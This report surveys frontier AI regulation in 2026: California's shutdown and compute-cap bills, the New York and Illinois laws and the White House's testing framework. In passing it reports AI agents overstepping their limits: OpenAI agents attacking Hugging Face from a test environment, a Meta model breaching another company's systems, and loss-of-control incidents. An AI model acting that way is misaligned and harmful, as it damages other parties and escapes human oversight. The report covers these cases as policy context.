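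In September 2026 Newsom signed an executive order on AI safety that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order convened experts to recommend changes to the state's safety laws and ways for companies or the state to shut down a dangerous model before it did more harm. It also directed agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws.

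SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. These auditors check only whether a system complies with state law. A model can comply fully with SB 53 and still be dangerous, because the developer writes its own safety framework.

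As the governor's office describes them, neither law requires frontier developers to undergo an assessment. When the office recommended mandatory outside oversight in November, it presented the idea as new. This sequence makes some sense, because the state can hardly require companies to use qualified assessors before deciding who is qualified.

A governor can do the following without the legislature:

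- convene experts and commission a report;
- set priorities for the agencies under his control;
- hurry the rules that an existing statute already allows those agencies to write.

Newsom cannot create a new duty for private developers, set a fine, or give the Office of Emergency Services power to halt a training run. He cannot direct Bonta's lawsuits either, because Californians elect their attorney general separately. In early December he was planning another order to let agencies put AI rules into effect faster, which would have the same limits. His successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January 2027 and could cancel either order, but not SB 813 or AB 1405.

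Officials can reduce some of the risk without regulating AI developers. On 30 September Newsom signed a law requiring gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and check the genetic material they ship, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). A novice who gets a model's help with a biological weapon still needs physical material, and the companies that sell it are easier to supervise than a model's answers.

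### The November recommendations

The experts' work contributed to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state released on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside advisers: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Nelson once led the White House science office, and Reich advised the federal AI Safety Institute.

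The report has no legal force. This table compares the report's main proposals with the law as of December 2026 and the bills that would implement them.

| Subject | Law in December 2026 | November recommendation | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Large developers write their own | The state sets a baseline for all AI developers | AB 1, for frontier developers only |
| Outside testing | A framework for assessors and a registry of auditors | Compulsory testing through training, development and deployment | AB 1 |
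| Incidents | Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures | Wider reporting | AB 1 |
| Emergency shutdown | No specific state power | Developers prepare verified shutdown protocols, and the state can order an immediate shutdown | AB 1 |
| Recursive self-improvement | No limit | The state can cap its development and use | SB 27 |

The first row involves an unstated political choice about which developers to regulate. A baseline for every AI developer would apply to startups, whose supporters played a large part in defeating SB 1047. AB 1 applies only to companies that train frontier models, and its strongest duties apply only to those that spend heavily.

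Newsom's position had changed considerably since 2024, when he worried about burdening even the basic functions of large models. In 2026 his Government Operations secretary, Nick Maduros, called safety and innovation "two sides of the same coin". Newsom made these recommendations with weeks left in office and will not have to sign or administer any of them. However, Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), though that pledge commits him more to speed than to any particular text.

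### The bills of December 2026

Legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on 7 December, including one that would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Three of these bills are the most directly relevant to frontier development.

| | AB 1 | SB 27 | SB 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
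| Aim | Inspect frontier models and stop dangerous ones | Slow AI research that AI itself carries out | Pause recursive self-improvement |
| Who faces the main duties | Frontier developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier research and development | Developers that spent over $1 billion on it in the past 12 months and have trained a model above 10^25 operations | Developers working on self-improving AI |
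| Main requirement | State-assigned evaluators inside the company | A cap on research computing, and a delay before new models can do AI research | A temporary moratorium |
| Hardest constraint | Finding enough evaluators | Passing in time, then measuring compliance | Winning votes, and defining what to pause |

AB 1 would rewrite SB 53. According to Mowshowitz, who endorses the bill, it would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. They would have to report a critical incident within 24 hours instead of 15 days, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The wider definition of an incident would cover the loss-of-control cases of summer 2026. The bill would also allow emergency orders to contain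 an incident or force a company to disclose information about it.

Much of AB 1 repeats SB 1047, the 2024 bill, with some parts now stronger. SB 1047 called for annual audits, while AB 1 would put evaluators inside the company continuously. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down, and AB 1 would let an agency order them to do it. AB 1 also replaces SB 53's revenue test with a spending test, so it would cover a company that trains huge models but sells very little.

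AB 1 has a good chance of reaching the governor. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author, and the bill follows most of the administration's recommendations.

**SB 27** is more radical because it would slow companies down even when nothing has gone wrong. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes two mechanisms that would start on 1 April 2027. The first would cap the percentage of a company's computing that it can use for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The second would impose a waiting period after the last change to a model's weights, during which the company could test the model and sell it to customers but could not use it to automate frontier AI research.

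If the waiting period were three months, a company that finished a model on 1 April could start selling it that day but could not use it to work on the next model until July. If the company retrained the model in June, the three months would start again.

The Office of Emergency Services would gain further powers in July 2027, such as the power to set a minimum share of computing for safety. It would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Companies would publish monthly reports on their computing, their models' capabilities and how much AI was speeding up their staff. The bill does not yet specify the percentage for the cap or the length of the waiting period.

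**SB 11** is the simplest of the three and the least likely to pass. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that McNerney proposed a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement, so SB 11 appears to be his bill. Another of his bills would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously. SB 11's moratorium goes beyond the November report, which recommended a power to cap self-improvement. It would also need a workable line between an engineer who uses AI to write code and a system that builds its own successor, and companies already do a good deal of work that falls between the two. SB 11 may be most useful for making SB 27 look moderate by comparison.

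### How much would a cap slow a company down?

The blank in SB 27 matters a great deal. To use invented numbers, suppose a company spends 60% of its computing on research and development, its total computing doubles every year, and the state caps the research share at 40%.

Research computing immediately falls by a third. But the company keeps buying chips, so it is back to its old level after t years, where

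0.4 × 2^t = 0.6, so t = log₂(1.5) ≈ 0.58 years

The cap puts the company's research computing about seven months behind where it would otherwise have been, and it stays that far behind as it keeps growing. To make the delay a full year, the state would have to halve the research share to 30%.

The company could also raise its own research allowance by adding computing for customers. Under a 40% cap, every three units it adds for customers allow it two more for research. Progress depends on more than computing, so the delay in capabilities could be shorter or longer than the delay in computing.

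Lifland and colleagues think the whole bill, SB 27, might gain about a year, and they call that estimate quite optimistic. Their doubts are worth taking seriously because they support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

### Objections

The main technical complaint about SB 27 is that its cap and waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues warn that a company could do its AI research with smaller models, which improve so fast that a new one may outperform an older large model that the waiting period still allows. Newsom made a similar objection to SB 1047's threshold in 2024. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing the exemption for smaller models, though the state would then have to monitor many more models.

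Timing is a problem for both main bills. An ordinary California law passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028. To start on 1 April 2027, SB 27 would have to pass as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. SB 53 won that much support in 2025, but it was a far milder bill. Even April may be too late if Lifland and colleagues are right, since one of these forecasters puts his median date for a superhuman AI researcher at May 2027. Forecasts this precise deserve some scepticism, but they show why supporters want to move before every detail is settled.

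Mowshowitz argues that the bills' serious restrictions fall only on the leading companies and would put them at a disadvantage. Some critics will say instead that the bills favour these companies, because rich firms can more easily afford expensive rules. Mowshowitz is right about SB 27, where a company can avoid the cap by spending less than $1 billion. The cap could even encourage the largest developers to hand their research to startups that are free to use the newest models, a problem Lifland and colleagues also raise.

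A more basic objection is that companies could slow down on their own if they are worried. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the launch of SB 27, answers that nobody is willing to risk falling behind. A rule that binds every competitor removes that fear, but companies within California's reach would still feel pressure if a developer outside it kept going at full speed.

Several employees of frontier companies expressed personal support for the bills within a day. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called them urgent and said he hoped Google would support them. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that governments would need to define the safe frontier in law in 2027, and a Microsoft paper calls for graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research. Neither statement commits Microsoft to supporting California's bills.

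### Can the state run it?

The strongest doubt about the programme is whether the state can administer it. California's Department of Justice said it could not absorb even the cost of enforcing SB 53, and AB 1 would need many more staff. Even four evaluators at each of five companies would require 20 people who can judge frontier work and are willing to turn down what those companies pay. Lawmakers are still learning what AI evaluators do and where their work can go wrong, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

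SB 813 and AB 1405 should help build a supply of assessors before AB 1 makes their work compulsory, and AB 1 provides for a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center that could hold some of the expertise needed. Having the state assign the evaluators also avoids a common problem in auditing, where a company picks an auditor who hopes to be hired again.

An emergency order to shut down a public product would be fairly easy to enforce, because anybody can see whether the product is still available. A shutdown is also technically possible, since Anthropic switched off two models in June after a single federal letter. Deciding when to order one is harder, because the Office of Emergency Services would have to act within hours, largely on information from the company whose product it might stop, and a mistaken order could cut off that company's customers. No order could recall a model whose weights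 the developer had already published.

A compute cap requires constant measurement. SB 27 lets each developer choose how to count its operations, so a company could pick the method that makes its research share look smallest. Independent verification of the monthly reports would not begin until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, and the regulator would have no power to audit in the meantime. The attorney general would have to detect a breach before any penalty could apply. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, or a percentage of global revenue if that is higher. A 30-day breach could therefore cost a developer at least $30 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

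SB 27's sponsors could fix much of this by moving verification earlier and writing a standard counting method into the bill. AB 1 is easier to administer and probably easier to pass, so it makes sense to put it first if the two bills compete for votes. AB 1's evaluators could also check the computing figures that SB 27 depends on.

Congress could still override California's work. A draft federal preemption bill, the Great American AI Act, could conflict with some of the state's proposed requirements for testing and controlling development, according to Newsweek. As of early December, nobody had formally introduced the bill. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum standard.

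## New York and Illinois adapt California's law

New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law based on SB 53, California's disclosure law of 2025. Both copy most of its text, including the compute threshold and the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and Illinois's takes effect in stages from the same date, so neither had been enforced by early December 2026.

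Passing such a law is politically easier for the second state than for the first. Its legislators can borrow definitions that companies and another governor have already fought over. Companies that comply in California have less reason to resist the same duties elsewhere, and a governor accused of driving the industry away can reply that it already follows these rules in California.

An exact copy of California's law, however, changes very little. SB 53 already binds the leading developers, so repeating it in New York would mainly let a second attorney general punish them, as Lapowsky argued in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. To do more, a second state has to add its own provisions, and each one has to win support separately.

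### What New York's legislature passed

New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, three months before SB 53 was finalized. That version resembled the vetoed SB 1047 more than it resembled SB 53.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. It defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The bill also covered models that took more than $5 million of computing to make from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, which means using a larger model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Legislators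 wanted that clause to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek.

These developers had to:

- write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, and show the state a nearly complete copy on request;
- keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests;
- put appropriate safeguards in place, and not deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
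- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The escape of a model's weights, or a model acting without a user's request, counted as a safety incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably have qualified.

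The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, as well as a court order. The bill that passed did not require an annual audit or include whistleblower protections, although some law firms' summaries list both. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, legislators had dropped the audit in an earlier amendment.

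### How the governor rewrote it

New York governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature passes a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that changes the first. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) explains that the governor, the Assembly and the Senate must all agree on the changes in private talks. Their agreement is informal and has no legal force, and the original bill remains the law until the second one replaces it. Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for open government, knew of no case where the second bill had failed.

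*How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins, 2024) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice her predecessor's rate. Legislators usually prefer an amended law to a veto because they can still announce that their bill passed. They had the votes to override her in the three sessions before the article appeared, but never did. Hochul's office also asked for sensitive bills in December, when few people were watching and little time remained. Advocates then find it hard to build enthusiasm for restoring the deleted parts, because the bill has officially become law.

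Hochul followed this pattern in December 2025, when she crossed out the whole RAISE Act and substituted text nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy and that a veto looked likely. Tech:NYC, the local industry group, argued that matching California would create a national standard.

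It is unclear how much industry pressure influenced Hochul. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched an ad against Bores that week, and one of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the ad had scared her. But Bores had recently raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign, and her rewrite went further than Tech:NYC had sought. Her spokesperson denied that donations played any part.

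Hochul's own reason was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had a point, since the bill never defined "unreasonable risk" or "appropriate safeguards", but her solution was to delete the duties rather than define the terms.

The two sides reached a deal. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the chapter amendment on 27 March 2026. The original, stronger text was due to take effect 90 days after signing, so it appears to have been in force for about a week in March.

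| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law after the March 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $100 million in computing costs | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million | No separate rule |
| Models posing an unreasonable risk | No deployment | No restriction |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count | 100 or more | More than 50 |
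| Reportable incidents | Evidence of increased risk is enough | Most require death or injury |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Hochul's first offer had California's 15-day deadline and a flat $1 million cap on fines. The legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the higher fine for repeat violations. They also won a requirement that developers describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, whereas SB 53 requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

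The faster deadline helps less than it seems to because it applies to California's narrow list of incidents, which may not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

The new office may be the bigger gain. It will collect incident reports and the summaries of risks from internal use that SB 53 also requires, and developers will pay its costs. Under the final text (New York State Senate, 2026), it can also write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements. California's legislators removed a similar but narrower power from SB 53. New York can therefore tighten its disclosure rules without another bill, if the office has the staff and the governor allows it. But the final law has none of SB 53's whistleblower protections, so the office will have to rely more on what companies choose to tell it.

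### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois legislators had several competing bills to choose from in 2026. Senator Bill Cunningham's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by accepting the European Union's requirements or signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had asked Newsom for similar treatment in 2025, but without the liability shield.

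Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, from Representative Daniel Didech, instead combined audits of frontier developers with child-safety rules for chatbots.

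The bill that became law was SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Didech sponsored. Edly-Allen filed its AI text on 19 May 2026 as an amendment to a bill introduced in January 2025. The Senate sent the bill to the House two days later. The House passed it unanimously on 27 May, and Governor JB Pritzker promised that day to sign it, according to *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026). He signed it on 6 July.

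OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). OpenAI preferred federal rules but told a Senate committee in April that aligned state laws could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". The trade group TechNet objected to the audits, saying private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards.

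TechNet's complaint is reasonable, but the auditors' job is fairly narrow. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, they check each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with its disclosure duties and followed its own safety framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that the next step would be to have outside evaluators judge the risk itself.

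The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may ban copying or note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get a redacted copy, so they may not see the details behind a worrying finding.

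Audits start in 2028, which gives companies time to find auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that few will be qualified, because financial auditors lack AI expertise and AI safety researchers often lack auditing experience. The long delay and limited scope probably made the audits easier for companies to accept. The audits dropped from SB 53 would have started even later, so the companies' support and Pritzker's willingness to sign probably mattered more than the start date.

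Illinois also restored the whistleblower protections missing from New York's law. A developer can comply with the whole act by meeting a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent, but only if that standard requires comparable audits. Unless Congress preempts Illinois's law, a weaker federal disclosure rule will not replace it.

### The three laws side by side

The California column follows the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database of AI laws.

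| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for large developers | Over $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Safety framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
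| Disclosure statement and fees | No | Statement every two years | Statement every year |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Warning of imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
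| Who sues for these penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |

### Is this a patchwork?

In its advertisement, Leading the Future accused the RAISE Act of "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules". One way to test this is to list what a large developer already complying with SB 53 would have to do differently.

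In New York, it would have to:

- report incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred;
- file a statement of its offices, contacts and major owners, and pay a share of the new office's costs;
- make sure its framework is detailed enough;
- send its summaries of internal risks to the new office.

In Illinois, it would have to:

- meet the same 72-hour deadline, reporting to two authorities;
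- file a similar statement every year and pay fees;
- publish its risk summaries in a machine-readable format;
- send its summaries of internal risks to the emergency management agency;
- tell its safety staff about their rights under Illinois law;
- hire an auditor every year from 2028.

These duties don't conflict, so a company can follow the strictest version of each rule everywhere. Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027 that it lost control of a model, which then injured someone, and that the danger has passed. The developer must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday, but has until 19 January to report to California. All three states ask for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use, so the developer can send them all the same report by Thursday.

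Latham & Watkins expects existing compliance programmes to need "only modest adjustments" apart from the audit. Law firms disagree about how to describe the state laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork", while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". The list above supports Crowell & Moring's description. Illinois also bars its cities from regulating frontier models, which prevents a patchwork inside the state.

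The complaint was more justified against the bill New York passed in June 2025, which covered companies based on a different test and, unlike SB 53, restricted deployment.

The penalties do add up across states. A large developer that failed to report two incidents would owe at most $2 million in California. Once all three laws are in force, it could owe $3 million for the first failure and $7 million for the second. The $10 million total is a quarter of what the June 2025 bill would have allowed in New York alone.

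The three laws may not stay this similar. New York's office could add its own reporting rules, and California could abandon the shared template. If AB 1 passes, New York and Illinois will still have California's old thresholds, and their legislators will have to decide whether to copy California again.

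## The White House and voluntary testing before release

State legislators spent months or years negotiating duties for frontier developers. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026, and within 60 days his agencies had designed a federal scheme for testing models before release, without a vote in Congress. But the scheme is voluntary for developers. An executive order binds the president's own agencies, and it can bind companies only where a statute already allows it. The administration was still keeping the scheme's terms secret in early November.

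### Earlier promises and rules

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These included testing models for dangers, with outside help, before release, sharing information about risks with governments and each other, protecting unreleased model weights, and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Nine more companies joined later. Companies faced no penalty for breaking these commitments. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some experts and smaller competitors feared the regulation under discussion would favour rich companies that had started early.

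Biden's executive order of October 2023 added some compulsory rules. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, their security and their test results. Other rules covered cloud companies with foreign customers. The Center for American Progress counts these as the order's only two main categories of regulation on business, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classifies the order as applying mainly to government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so the reporting duty lasted less than 15 months.

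The government's testing agreements with AI companies continued under the new president. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it early access to their models. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI as well, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Commerce Department had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match Trump's AI policy.

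Before the June order, the government could already test models from five leading developers. Funding limited this testing more than access did. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which the think tank considers too little for reliable, systematic testing.

### How the order came about

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and officials began to consider more oversight. By early May the press was reporting that the administration might require developers to get clearance before releasing new models. The White House planned to sign an order on 21 May and invited AI executives to the Oval Office, but abruptly postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from industry leaders and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised Trump on AI. Trump signed the order 12 days later.

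The callers seem to have gained little apart from the delay. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the postponed draft as nearly identical to the order Trump signed. The clause ruling out mandatory licensing looks like a concession to industry, but it may well have been in the May draft too.

Government lawyers were also still at work. A later lawsuit revealed that a seven-page draft dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing, covers a discussion of legal authorities with the Office of Legal Counsel, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The administration has withheld the draft, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers or the lobbying changed anything.

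Nobody outside the White House could formally veto the order. A president acting alone avoids the committees and floor votes that reshaped SB 53. But a few people with access to him can still delay a measure at the last minute, and the public sees less of what they ask for.

### How the scheme works

The order gives the main work to the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They must consult several White House officials and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. The Federal Register text does not mention CAISI.

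These agencies had to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". State laws use computing power as a proxy for danger, but this test measures what a model can do, which is closer to what Newsom asked for when he vetoed SB 1047.

| Step | Who acts | What the order leaves open |
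|---|---|---|
| Ask whether a model is covered | The developer, if it chooses | What happens if it never asks |
| Decide whether the model is covered | The NSA director, after consulting other officials | The threshold, which is part of a classified process |
| Give the government access | The developer, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Any minimum period |
| Choose the trusted partners | The developer and the government together | The criteria |
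| Release the model | The developer | What happens if the tests go badly |

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected cybersecurity firms and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government could have the model from 1 September, because the 30 days end when the trusted partners receive it, not when the public does. The order doesn't explain how the period works for a developer that skips the partner stage.

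The scheme makes most sense as a way to give defenders a head start. The order also set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. If a new model can discover thousands of flaws, hospitals, banks and utilities benefit from fixing theirs before criminals get the same tool. That requires early access and some cooperation, but not the power to forbid the release.

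As a general safety measure, the scheme has two large gaps. It covers only cyber capability, so it would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help a novice make a biological weapon. It also concentrates on the weeks before release, although some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before then. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment. In August, Meta became the third major developer to disclose that a model had breached another company's systems during safety testing (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

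The choice of agencies is also disputed. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the order relies on intelligence and cyber-defence agencies, with NIST in a supporting role, and argues that CAISI should lead. Some members of Congress want to establish CAISI in statute. But in June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The NSA has the better claim to judge hacking ability, since much of the relevant knowledge is secret, but that doesn't explain why CAISI had to pause its public reports.

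### A voluntary scheme next to a real threat

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not check users' nationality at scale, so the rule amounted to a worldwide shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by law professor Alan Rozenshtein.

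The Center for American Progress calls this a "stark contradiction" of the order's promise not to create mandatory licensing. That is a fair political criticism, but legally the promise was narrower. The clause provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises licensing, and a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The promise therefore limited only what officials could justify by citing the June order, and the Commerce Department relied on export law instead.

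On 26 June, OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which had no stated legal force. The company told the government which partners were taking part, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change of plan as "bad news". Axios reported the administration's approval of a broad release on 8 July, so the request had held back a major product for about 12 days.

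This is the best evidence that voluntary review can delay a release, though it predates the framework. It is weaker evidence that the same would happen under an administration that lacked the will or the export powers to punish a refusal. It also worries people who would welcome a lawful power to stop dangerous models. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. No such case is known, but nothing in the order would prevent it.

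War on the Rocks warns that each unpredictable pause also gives customers a reason to switch to Chinese models, which are cheaper and almost as capable. It concludes that the United States needs the kind of formal licensing body that Trump's order was written to avoid. A company might even prefer a published licensing rule to an informal phone call, because it could plan around the rule.

### The framework nobody can read

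The order's deadline for the framework was 1 August. In early July the administration was negotiating release standards with the companies, according to the Financial Times, as cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework had been finished on time, but would not describe it.

Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that staff briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft the next day. The order had told agencies to design the framework with developers, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before that meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

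Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the administration planned to share the details of its AI framework only with participating companies. A smaller developer therefore had to decide whether to join before seeing them. Critics told Nolan that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the administration to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had been largely absent from the preview.

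The framework would exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This would spare small developers a burden and avoid giving an advantage to Chinese open models, whose developers would ignore the scheme anyway. But testing before release matters most for open models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. If an exempt model turned out to be very good at hacking, defenders would get no head start.

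The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that were still unanswered, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating company may still share its models with foreign governments. The second question is important for Britain's AISI, which also depends on early access.

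The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to get the text. It had first requested the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal documents (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September it narrowed its request to four items: the framework, the terms companies receive for joining the clearinghouse, the list of trusted partners, and the legal authority for the scheme.

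The government answered on 30 October. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. One record is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified information, information that another statute protects, and privileged internal documents. It withheld the records despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

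The exemption for internal documents seems unlikely to cover a finished policy that officials have already presented to companies. But a judge who accepts that the whole text is properly classified would not have to decide that question. The framework was still secret on 6 November, the date of Bot Mutiny's report.

### A second set of promises

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a White House meeting. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* sets out the four layers of control that each company promised:

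- internal monitoring of models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing independently;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems.

This fills some of the June order's gaps by covering more than cyber capability and by starting monitoring during training instead of in the weeks before release. The outside check resembles Illinois's audit in that it tests whether a company's own controls work as intended. But Illinois will require a published summary and can fine a company that ignores the law.

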